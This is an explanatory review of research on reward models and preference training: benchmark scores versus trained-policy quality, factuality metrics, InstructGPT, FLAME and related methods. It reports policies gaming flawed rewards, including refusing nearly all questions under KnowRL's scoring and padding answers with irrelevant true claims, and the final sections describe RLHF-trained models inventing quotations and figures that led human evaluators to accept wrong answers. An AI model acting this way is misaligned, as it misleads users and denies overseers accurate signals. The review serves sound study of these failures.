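Removing length bias from reward models may do little for their accuracy, even when the correction works. When the reward models chose among 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the correction raised the share of correct choices from 62.1% to 62.8%. There was little bias to remove in that test because scores correlated only weakly with length among answers to the same question.

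### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Many newer reward models are language models that write out reasons before giving a verdict, so researchers can check the reasons as well as the verdict. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took expert comparisons of responses, with written explanations, and broke each explanation into separate points. They asked 19 language models to compare the same responses and give reasons, then measured the share of the experts' points that each model found.

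One request was for advertisements of up to 100 characters for an app called Tips. Of two responses, experts preferred the second, mainly because the first left out the app's name and broke the limit. OpenAI's o3 also chose the second and found three of the experts' four points. The smaller o3-mini made the same choice but found none of them. It praised the emojis and noted that the second response was labelled "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length.

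Across all the comparisons, the two models chose the experts' preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini found only about half as many of the experts' points as the other model. Even the best models found only around 40% of those points. This percentage is an imperfect guide to how a model judges, because a model can have good reasons that the experts didn't mention, and the reasons it writes may not be what determined its verdict.

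Training a 30-billion-parameter model only on verdicts about which of two responses was better made its reasons worse. The share of experts' points that it found fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding the model for both the verdict and the reasons raised the share of experts' points it found to 37%.

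Wang and colleagues then trained a policy with each version as the reward model. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard, a benchmark scored by a model judge, the policy trained with the reason-checking version scored 69%, compared with 62% for the other. On difficult general prompts the scores were 21% and 19%, a difference that could be due to chance. Better reasons seem to make a reward model more useful for some tasks, though this evidence comes from a model's judgements.

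### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such benchmark, with 1,865 prompts covering factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and three other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must give its highest score to the one good response out of four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best reward model in the paper's table scored 84.1% overall and 84.6% on factual accuracy. Fein and colleagues tested the same model and found that it favoured answers agreeing with a mistaken user on 31% of questions it could otherwise get right, so a high benchmark score doesn't rule out a serious bias.

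RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, most of which have checkable answers. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Scores on the factual-accuracy prompts were the best predictor.

RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of similar quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they were built from a different model than the policy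 was. Results also suffered when the reward model was trained on different prompts from the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for successful RLHF but not sufficient.

Studies of other benchmarks also find that, among strong reward models, accuracy is a poor guide to results after RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), Nvidia's researchers found that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its score largely by writing longer answers, while with a 72-billion-parameter one, answer length stayed much more stable.

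Part of the problem is that strong reward models have very similar accuracy. In *R-Align* (2026), reward models that all chose correctly between 73% and 76% of the time produced policies of differing quality, and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with policy quality. A score that also considered the reward models' reasons had a correlation of 0.95. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although some matter much more than others in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting each mistake by how much it would harm the policy. The weighted scores usually predicted the results of RLHF better than accuracy, but in some experiments the correlation was still weak.

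## Does preference training make summaries and answers more accurate?

Preference training can raise or lower the accuracy of responses, and the result often depends on the baseline used for comparison. InstructGPT invented facts less often than plain GPT-3 but more often than its own supervised baseline. In later experiments, ordinary preference training produced responses that model judges preferred more often but that scored lower on accuracy. These findings come from measures of the accuracy of a response's claims rather than how much people like it, and such measures also have weaknesses.

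### Measuring accuracy without preferences

To check whether a summary is faithful to its source, researchers often use an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. AlignScore, a common measure of this kind, splits the source into chunks, rates how well they support the summary and combines the results into one score, given here out of 100. It measures only faithfulness, so a summary can score well by copying sentences from the source or leaving out anything difficult.

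A long answer to an open question has no source text to compare it with. FActScore therefore uses a language model to split the answer into short claims, looks for each claim in a reference such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the reference supports. VeriScore extracts only claims that someone could verify, and looks for evidence with a web search. It also gives credit for detail. If an answer contains *T* claims, of which *S* have support, and a good answer would contain *K* supported claims, then:

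$$P = \frac{S}{T} \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\ 1\right) \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

*P* is precision, the share of claims that are supported. *R* is recall, which rises with the number of supported claims until that number reaches *K*. F₁ is high only if both are high.

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Marie Curie and receives this answer: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and taught at Oxford." It makes five claims (the birthplace, the birth year, two prizes and the post at Oxford), and only the last is false. The table gives the scores for this answer and three variations on it, with *K* set at 8.

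| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Precision | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 4 | 5 | 80% | 0.62 |
| "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.22 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| The original plus four true remarks about Warsaw, Oxford and chemistry | 8 | 9 | 89% | 0.94 |

A short answer gets perfect precision, though its brevity lowers its F₁. Padding an answer raises both scores, even though the false claim remains and the reader learns nothing more about Curie.

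A refusal contains no claims, so researchers have to decide how to count it. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) counted refusals as fully supported when calculating FActScore. One of the paper's models declined to write 252 of 500 biographies and scored 76.4, although only 56.2% of the claims in the biographies it did write were supported.

Short questions with a known answer are easier to mark. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of such questions, a model judge marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Here too, a model can improve one of its scores by declining to answer. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 500 SimpleQA questions before and after training it with a method called KnowRL. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0% to 5.7%. But the share of questions it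 declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

Claim-based scores are approximate even when nobody games them. Two researchers on the same study labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's results. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the researchers agreed with each other on 78%. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it probably makes answers look less accurate than they are. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points, more than the difference between most of the methods in the study, so scores from different studies are hard to compare. A claim can also be false even when a page supports it, as GopherCite's answers on TruthfulQA showed.

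### InstructGPT and its two baselines

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, gives accuracy figures for GPT-3, the supervised baseline and the final model. For tasks that should draw only on a given text, such as summarising an article or answering questions about it, labellers marked whether each response included information that was not in the text. The post also gives results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

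| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised baseline | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with invented facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

InstructGPT invented facts less than half as often as GPT-3, but more than twice as often as the supervised baseline, so preference training made the model less faithful than supervised training alone. On TruthfulQA, however, RLHF produced a large gain, while supervised training produced none.

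The InstructGPT paper reports that InstructGPT invented facts at a rate of 21%, and GPT-3 at 41%. After rounding, the GPT-3 figure matches the post's, but the InstructGPT figure is slightly different. Both documents combine results from models of different sizes, so combining sizes can't explain the gap. Ouyang and colleagues trained two RLHF versions, one of which was also trained further on text from GPT-3's original training data. In the paper, "InstructGPT" normally means this version. The post's figure might describe the other one, but neither document explains the difference. With either figure, InstructGPT invented facts at more than twice the supervised baseline's rate.

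One possible reason is that labellers put helpfulness first when they judged responses for training, but the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A response that added useful but unsupported detail could have done well in training and badly in the final evaluations. The researchers did not test this explanation.

A table in the paper's appendix breaks down the TruthfulQA results by model size. It shows the percentage of answers that were both true and informative, according to models trained to grade them, when the prompt contained six sample questions and answers.

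| Training | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 25.1 |
| Supervised baseline | 26.7 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| RLHF | 52.4 | 57.4 | 75.2 |
| RLHF with practice on ordinary text (InstructGPT) | 28.5 | 46.4 | 68.9 |

The supervised baseline beat GPT-3 at every size here, so the small drop between them in the post may not mean much. The gain from RLHF is much larger, but for InstructGPT it depended heavily on model size, with a lead over the supervised baseline of less than 2 points for the smallest model and almost 42 for the largest.

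These results also offer some indirect evidence on calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so it should be able to decline the questions it would get wrong. One prompt told the models to answer "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. The table gives the results for the largest models. The last column is an estimate that treats every false answer as informative.

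| Training | True | True and informative | Share of informative answers that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.8% | 24.2% | 30% |
| Supervised baseline | 85.2% | 20.6% | 58% |
| RLHF | 94.4% | 58.8% | 91% |
| InstructGPT | 61.0% | 31.5% | 45% |

The supervised baseline gave a high proportion of true answers, but about three-quarters of those were uninformative. RLHF alone gave nearly three times as many answers that were both true and informative. Without the instruction to decline, 71.2% of InstructGPT's answers were true, 10 points more than with it. With the instruction but without the sample questions, however, 81.5% were true. Since the two RLHF versions behaved so differently, these results don't show that RLHF in general makes a model better or worse at identifying questions it can't answer correctly.

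Ouyang and colleagues also found that RLHF lowered scores on some older reading tests. On SQuAD v2, which asks questions about a passage, the largest GPT-3 model scored 64.3 out of 100, the supervised baseline 57.7 and the RLHF model 43.7. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the expected one, so it penalises correct but wordy answers. The prompt included four example passages with questions and answers, which should have shown the models what kind of answer to give, but the RLHF model still trailed the supervised baseline by 14 points. InstructGPT, which was also trained on ordinary text, recovered most of the loss, scoring 69.9 with worked examples, about the same as GPT-3. On DROP, which often requires arithmetic with figures from a paragraph, InstructGPT scored 15.2 without examples, far below GPT-3's 27.5. The supervised baseline scored 15.8, so nearly all of that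 loss came before the preference training.

### Why training can add errors

In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues proposed two reasons why fine-tuning might make a model less accurate. Supervised examples may contain facts that the model never learned, and preference training may reward long, detailed answers.

The researchers tested the first idea by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write biographies. The model wrote some of the training examples on its own and others with access to retrieved documents, which made those biographies much more accurate. The training set covered 500 people, and the test set covered another 183.

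| Training | FActScore | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| None, but with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Supervised, on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Supervised, on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, preferring its own more accurate biographies | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
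| DPO, preferring biographies written with documents | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the more accurate examples made the model less accurate. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reproduce facts it hasn't already learned learns to make specific-sounding claims even when it has no information to support them. Preference training with DPO made the problem much worse, because it pushed the model towards the biographies written with documents and away from what it would have written without them. DPO improved accuracy when both responses in a pair came from the model itself.

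A general problem with preference training is that labellers often prefer a response that contains a fact the policy could not have known. The reward then favours responses with such facts, but the policy may only be able to learn to write as if it knew them.

The second cause is that judges may prefer detail, which rewards the model for adding claims even after it has run out of reliable information. These extra claims are more likely to be wrong, and a single score for the whole response does little to discourage them.

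Lin and colleagues designed FLAME to avoid both problems. It first uses a model to identify instructions that call for facts. For those instructions, the supervised examples come from the original model instead of people, and the DPO stage includes extra pairs chosen for accuracy. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, FLAME scored 5.6 points higher on biographies than standard training did. It was also about as helpful, winning 51.2% of comparisons with the standard model on AlpacaEval, which uses a model to judge responses to general instructions.

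Amatya and colleagues later retrained all the models in this experiment. The table compares the retrained models' FActScores for biographies with the published scores. It also gives the retrained models' win rates against the model with standard training in both stages.

| Supervised stage | Preference stage | FActScore, published | FActScore, retrained | Win rate, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
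| Standard | None | 44.7 | 53.9 | 26.1% |
| Standard | Standard DPO | 42.3 | 51.6 | 50% (itself) |
| FLAME | None | 49.5 | 54.6 | 19.3% |
| FLAME | FLAME | 47.9 | 54.2 | 37.7% |

Standard DPO lowered FActScore by 2.4 points in the original experiment and 2.3 in the retrained one. In the second experiment, the DPO model still won about 74% of comparisons with its supervised baseline, so a large gain in preference came with a small loss of accuracy. The preferences used for DPO came from the supervised model judging its own responses, a method called self-rewarding, and not from people. The result shows that training on general preferences can reduce accuracy, but human labellers might have penalised false claims more heavily.

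FLAME's advantage was less stable, falling from 5.6 points to 2.6 in the retrained models. Those models also did not support the claim that FLAME improves accuracy without reducing helpfulness. Amatya and colleagues had to use different reward models and a newer judge, which may explain part of the difference. In the published figures, 4.8 of the 5.6 points were already present after the supervised stage. FLAME's preference stage then lowered the score slightly, though by less than standard DPO did.

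Becker and colleagues tested FLAME's supervised stage on a newer and much smaller model, Qwen 3 4B. After training on FLAME-style examples, the model wrote biographies in which 34.0% of the claims were supported, compared with 36.0% after ordinary supervised training. One likely reason is that a model's own answers can contain false claims, which FLAME's supervised stage doesn't remove.

The researchers got better results by testing what the model knew. For each factual claim in a human-written example, they wrote five questions and had the original model answer each one twice. They counted the claim as known if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to no more than two contradicted it. They rewrote the examples without the unknown claims, which made up about a fifth of the total. After the model was trained on these examples, 56.2% of the claims in its biographies were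 supported, but it refused 252 of the 500 requests instead of 4, and the total number of supported claims fell by half. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model had made things up, so most were justified. However, the higher share of supported claims doesn't mean the model had learned more facts.

Preference training can do better than supervised training. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised training substantially increased false answers, while RLHF improved on both the supervised model and the untuned one. The paper's measure of truthfulness combines correct answers, false answers and appropriate refusals. Even with RLHF, it was difficult to reduce false answers without also losing correct ones.

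### Faithfulness of RLHF summaries

The most direct recent comparison for summaries is Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*. They compared models before and after RLHF on the Reddit summarisation data, whose preference labels record people's overall judgements. They also trained models with their own method. FactCC in the table is a second automatic measure of whether a summary agrees with its source. Higher scores are better on both measures.

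| Model | Baseline | AlignScore: baseline | AlignScore: RLHF | AlignScore: new method | FactCC: baseline | FactCC: RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 0.4 billion parameters | Supervised | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 | 43.2 | 41.5 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | Supervised | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 | 30.9 | 34.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2, 3 billion | Released model, already trained with RLHF | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 73.7 | 64.1 |

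RLHF lowered AlignScore for all three models, by a lot for the two older ones, BART and GPT-J, and by only 1.2 points for LLaMA. LLaMA's baseline was not a purely supervised model, so its result measures the effect of more RLHF on top of what its developers had already done. FactCC also fell for BART and LLaMA but rose for GPT-J. LLaMA's drop was much larger on FactCC than on AlignScore, so the size of the effect depends on the measure.

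Again, the most faithful summaries were not the preferred ones. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge the overall quality of summaries of 500 Reddit posts. Summaries from their own method won 39–43% of comparisons with the RLHF summaries and 43–47% with the baselines. From the judge's explanations, they found that it favoured summaries with more detail, including detail that Ye and colleagues considered excessive. Their own models left out more detail, which lowered the risk of a mistake.

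The new method trains on automatic measures instead of human judgements. A model writes two similar summaries of the same post, and two scoring programs compare them with the source. If both programs score the same summary higher, the pair becomes training data for DPO. The programs disagreed on about 30% of pairs, which the researchers discarded. One program is an entailment model, like AlignScore, so a policy trained on its scores may learn habits that raise both scores. No people checked the summaries for faithfulness, so the gains in the table may overstate the real improvement.

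That objection applies less to the drop after RLHF, because neither AlignScore nor FactCC was used in the RLHF training. But the drop conflicts with the original Reddit experiment, in which labellers rated the feedback models' summaries as more accurate than the supervised baselines'. The labellers may have missed small errors that AlignScore detected, or AlignScore may have scored accurate paraphrases too low. The models and training runs also differed. Human checks of the same summaries would help settle the question.

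### Rewarding accuracy directly

If preference data favours inaccurate responses, developers could change the data. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that annotators often prefer a fluent or confident response that is wrong. Its method labels each response as factual or not, then reverses the preference in any pair where a non-factual response was preferred to a factual one. Other methods reward accuracy directly, usually by checking claims or comparing answers with an answer key.

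Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods designed to make models more accurate:

- FLAME, described above.
- FactAlign, which labels whole responses and single sentences as good or bad after checking their claims.
- KnowRL, which gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, along with rewards for format and for accurate reasoning.
- FactGRPO, which rewards a long answer for its supported claims.
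- FAITH, which estimates whether the model knows an answer and adjusts the reward accordingly.

The researchers first repeated each of the five experiments as closely as they could, and none reproduced in full. FactAlign's released model beat its starting point by 2.7 points, but a version the researchers trained without part of the original data mixture got worse by 2.6 points. FAITH's final training stage added 0.33 points on average instead of the published 1.20. For FactGRPO, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, compared with a published rise from 25.9% to 47.1%, but this run had only about a tenth of the original training.

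They then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and ran the same tests on each resulting model. The table shows percentages. The last column counts only claims relevant to the request.

| Training | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: declined | TruthfulQA: correct | Biographies: precision | Biographies: precision, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 3.4 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 |
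| FLAME | 3.2 | 85.1 | 42.4 | 33.8 | 29.4 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 81.3 | 43.5 | 34.3 | 28.4 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 82.2 | 40.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 37.4 | 37.2 |

FAITH achieved high precision on biographies by writing very little. It was trained on short answers, and its biographies averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims. The only other statistically significant gain was a 0.017 rise in FactGRPO's F₁ on biographies, counting only relevant claims. On TruthfulQA, FactGRPO lost about 18 points and FAITH about 25.

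The rewards help to explain these results. KnowRL's points for answers make declining attractive. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, an attempt earns on average:

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

Declining earns a reward of 1, so attempting an answer has a higher expected reward only if *p* is above two-thirds. A model that can answer few of the questions correctly therefore gets the most reward by refusing almost all of them, and four of the researchers' training runs ended with 97% to 100% refusals. Refusals stayed at about 0.2% during training in a run that began with the supervised stage described in the KnowRL paper and used the paper's lower learning rate. The incentive was the same in every run, so the outcome also depended on how training began and on the learning rate.

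FactGRPO's reward has a different weakness. Its main term is the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims:

$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

The Marie Curie answer above would earn 4/6, or 0.67, and adding the four irrelevant remarks would raise that to 8/10, or 0.80. The reward also includes a relevance term, but that term contributed little, and in the biographies the total reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims.

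Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, where a policy exploits a flaw in its reward. Their evidence that the reward has the flaw is strong, but their evidence that FactGRPO learned to exploit it is weaker. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained irrelevant claims, which is at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for methods that wrote full-length biographies. Longer training might have changed this.

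The researchers also used each method's reward to score the responses of all the others, adjusting for length. The rewards produced different rankings, though the rankings should have been similar if they all measured accuracy. FLAME's reward ranked the original model's responses above FLAME's own. KnowRL's and FAITH's rewards both ranked FLAME's responses above the original model's, but none of the benchmarks did. FactGRPO's reward ranked its own responses first, but only because all the other methods' responses failed its format check.

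These results come from one training run per method on a fairly small model, with less training than in the original papers, so they don't rule out larger gains. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, found a larger gain when they used VeriScore as the reward. Llama 3.1 8B's average score over five sets of questions rose from 61.5 to 68.0, while the scores of three Qwen 3 models changed by −0.7, −0.5 and +1.7 points. VeriScore was also the test, so the training may have improved the score more than the accuracy.

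### Recent scores for open models

Scores published in 2026 measure the accuracy of some small, freely available chatbots. These have 3 to 14 billion parameters and much less knowledge than the leading commercial chatbots.

The models do fairly well on summaries, where the source is available. Ye and colleagues report AlignScores on Reddit posts of 91.4 for LLaMA 3.2 and 89.1 for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On XSum's news articles, the scores were 86.1 and 82.5.

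When a chatbot has no source text, its accuracy depends much more on the subject. Becker and colleagues tested Alibaba's released chatbot version of Qwen 3 4B on 500 varied topics, such as places, companies and computing terms, and found support for 85.9% of its claims. For biographies the figure was 60.5%, even though the model declined to write almost half of them. Luo and colleagues found a similar gap in the larger Qwen 3 14B, which scored an F₁ of 43.5 out of 100 on biographies and 76.1 on general factual instructions. Short questions about obscure facts are harder still. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 3.4% correctly and 15.4% wrongly, and declined the rest.

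These scores are for whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of preference training. After the same Qwen 3 4B base model had supervised training on about 3,500 conversations, 36.0% of its biographical claims were supported, compared with 60.5% for Alibaba's version. The 24.5-point gap reflects both everything Alibaba did after the initial training and a large difference in caution, since the supervised model declined to write 4 of the 500 biographies and Alibaba's declined 243.

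## Does preference training make wrong answers more convincing?

In one experiment, preference training made a model's wrong answers more convincing. People accepted 65–70% of them, up from 41–47% before the training, while the model's accuracy stayed about the same. Another team later found that the model had trained on short fragments of the texts it was answering questions about, and that the reward model had not seen those texts at all. When this team used the full texts and made several other changes, similar training made a newer model much more accurate. The team did not repeat the test with people, so we don't know how convincing the newer model's remaining errors would be.

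### The experiment

Wen and colleagues used two-option QuALITY questions, in which the policy picks an answer about a long passage and argues for it. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to imitate 531 example answers and arguments, which gave them a supervised baseline. They then ran PPO twice, with a different reward model each time:

- The *task-specific* reward model learned from people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions. Those people had no time limit.
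- The *general* reward model learned from 38,716 votes on Chatbot Arena, the site now called LMArena.

The researchers hired 45 freelancers to judge the model's answers and kept 35 after a practice round, dropping those who did badly, especially by agreeing with whatever the model argued. Most of the 35 were teachers, writers, editors or students. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, using the question, the full passage and the model's argument. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. They rated their confidence in the answer on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval. Evaluators did not know which version of the model had written an argument, and none of them saw the same question twice.

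Approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward model and 9.4 with the general one. Correctness barely changed, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape policies, puts the change at −1.8 points for the general reward model. People approved of more answers even though no more of them were right, whereas in overoptimisation people eventually like the responses less.

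The evaluators also made more mistakes. The table shows how often they misjudged answers overall and how often they accepted wrong ones.

| Reward model | Misjudged answers, before | Misjudged answers, after | False approval rate, before | False approval rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. In a parallel programming experiment, the overall approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, and the approval rate for incorrect programs rose by 18.3.

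### Why count only shared mistakes?

The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept:

$$\text{false approval rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept, only on questions that both the baseline and the tuned model got wrong. Without this restriction, the rate could rise simply because the model improved. Suppose a baseline gets 50 easy and 50 hard questions wrong, and evaluators accept 20% of its wrong answers to the easy questions and 60% to the hard ones. Its false approval rate is 40%. If training leads the model to answer all the easy questions correctly and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 60%, even though the remaining wrong answers are no more convincing than before.

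The restriction has another advantage when a question has only two possible answers. If both versions are wrong, they have picked the same answer, so evaluators can differ only in how they respond to the arguments.

To get enough of these questions, the researchers sampled 100 that both versions answered correctly, 100 that both answered incorrectly, and 50 that only one answered correctly. They then reweighted the results to estimate approval and error rates for the whole dataset. The false approval rates are therefore based on about 100 questions.

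Training might have made all the arguments more persuasive, including those for right answers. The published figures allow a rough test of this. Let *T* be the share of right answers that evaluators approve and *F* the share of wrong ones. If half of the answers are right, then:

$$\text{approval} = \frac{T+F}{2} \qquad \text{error} = \frac{(1-T)+F}{2}$$

Adding the change in approval to the change in error gives the change in *F*, the approval rate for wrong answers. Subtracting the change in error from the change in approval gives the change in *T*, the approval rate for right answers. With the general reward model, *F* rose by about 17 points and *T* by about 2. With the task-specific reward model, *F* rose by about 22 points and *T* fell by about 10. These estimates assume that accuracy stayed near 50%, but they suggest that evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong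 ones as well as more trusting.

### How the arguments changed

Error rates rose for most evaluators, 71% with the task-specific reward model and 76% with the general one, so a few gullible people do not account for the increase. A statistical test of the average increase gave p = 0.003 in both cases. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions, so reduced effort does not explain it either.

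Both the baseline and the tuned policies invented evidence, but evaluators often found the baseline's inventions irrelevant or nonsensical. The baseline also sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The tuned policies argued more consistently and used more plausible evidence. One question asked whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, were robots or aliens. The baseline and a tuned policy both wrongly chose aliens and quoted the story. One evaluator noticed that the baseline's quotation did not support its answer, but another wrote that the tuned policy's argument provided the evidence needed. On a question about academic publishing, a tuned policy made up figures for the economic benefits of free access to journals, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree.

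Wen and colleagues also trained a policy that was rewarded only for choosing the right option. Its accuracy improved, and false approval rose far less than in the main runs. This reward did not encourage better arguments, and evaluators often found the policy's explanations unconvincing and marked themselves unsure. The result supports the view that the learned rewards made the arguments more persuasive. It doesn't show what would happen with a reward model that scored good arguments highly and also detected wrong answers.

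### The missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment. When they ran the original code with the general reward model, the tuned policy gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its responses. Even the supervised baseline that Wen and colleagues had released chose B 88.5% of the time.

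Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing text. The code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was necessary, but far less. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the answer.

The reward models received even less information: the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but no part of the passage. When the policy can't find the answer, it has to guess, and a reward model without the passage can't distinguish right guesses from wrong ones. It can still score one argument above another, and inventing a quotation carries no penalty because there is no text to check it against. Under those conditions, the policy can raise its reward almost only by learning to argue better.

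Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions none of this, though it describes its method as a standard RLHF pipeline. Their objection is slightly too strong, because a table in the appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it, so few readers would have noticed the problem.

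Running the original code reproduced the original pattern in training, with the reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. Chandna and colleagues then made several changes at once:

- The policy and the reward model both received the full passage.
- Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters and room for much longer texts, replaced Llama 2.
- The policy wrote its reasoning before its answer instead of afterwards.
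- A new prompt for the reward model told it which quotations matched the passage word for word.

Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Because so much had changed, the researchers ran an ablation, undoing one change to measure its effect. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the 23-point gain depended on access to the full text.

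The ablation also weakens part of their explanation. They attribute the reward hacking in the original run entirely to the missing text. But they define reward hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy, and that pattern did not return when they removed the text again. They had also changed the model and the prompts, so at least one of these changes must have mattered too, but they did not test them separately. Their definition is also narrow, since it excludes a policy whose arguments become more persuasive while its accuracy stays at chance, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

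Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the original study's human evaluation, so they have no false approval rate for either of their new policies. They also did not retrain with the study's task-specific reward model, although they expect the same problems there. Each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and their budget did not cover further tests.

### The reply

Wen and colleagues replied in an earlier version of the critique (2025) on the forum LessWrong. They defend the imperfect reward models as part of the design, since they wanted to study RLHF with flawed supervision. They did not instruct the model to deceive anyone, train it on deceptive examples or deliberately reward deception. They argue that using a reward a policy can exploit is not the same as setting out to produce bad behaviour, because otherwise training on ROUGE would count too.

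They make two arguments that their setup is realistic. First, popular reinforcement learning software commonly cuts long inputs, and while the largest AI companies may be able to afford training on full texts, many others can't. Second, real evaluators with limited time cannot check every answer against a long article, so withholding the passage from the task-specific reward model imitates their situation. Earlier experiments on QuALITY also used judges who could not read the passage.

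The argument about cut inputs shows that the problem can occur outside this experiment, but not that developers often train on questions the model has no means of answering. A developer who found such questions in the training data would have good reason to remove them.

The comparison with busy evaluators is only partly convincing. A person with three minutes can search the passage for a quotation, as the study's own evaluators could, but the reward model couldn't check anything. The judges in the earlier experiments also had help, including software that confirmed whether a quotation was genuine. The argument also doesn't apply to the general reward model, which learned from users who could read their entire prompts.

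Wen and colleagues now describe the study as a "model organism", meaning a model built to study a particular failure. This is more modest than the paper's claim to have found the behaviour in standard practice. They accept that the line between intended and unintended deception is debatable, but maintain that the deception in their study was unintended.

### What survives

The critique leaves the human results intact. People who had the passage in front of them and a financial incentive to be right accepted many more wrong answers after the policies were trained. The policies had learned to satisfy a reward model and had never trained against these evaluators, yet what they learned also persuaded people. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general risk, and say that training on user feedback has already led to such behaviour in real products.

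The experiment therefore shows what can happen when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information to determine what is true. It doesn't establish how common that situation is, which probably varies by task. In the Reddit summarisation experiment, the policy, the reward model and the labellers all had the whole post. A request for a long answer about an obscure subject is more like the flawed experiment, because the policy may lack the facts and a labeller may have no quick way to check them.

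Even if training does make each error more convincing, users could still come across fewer convincing errors. The share of all answers that are wrong but accepted is:

$$(1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{false approval rate}$$

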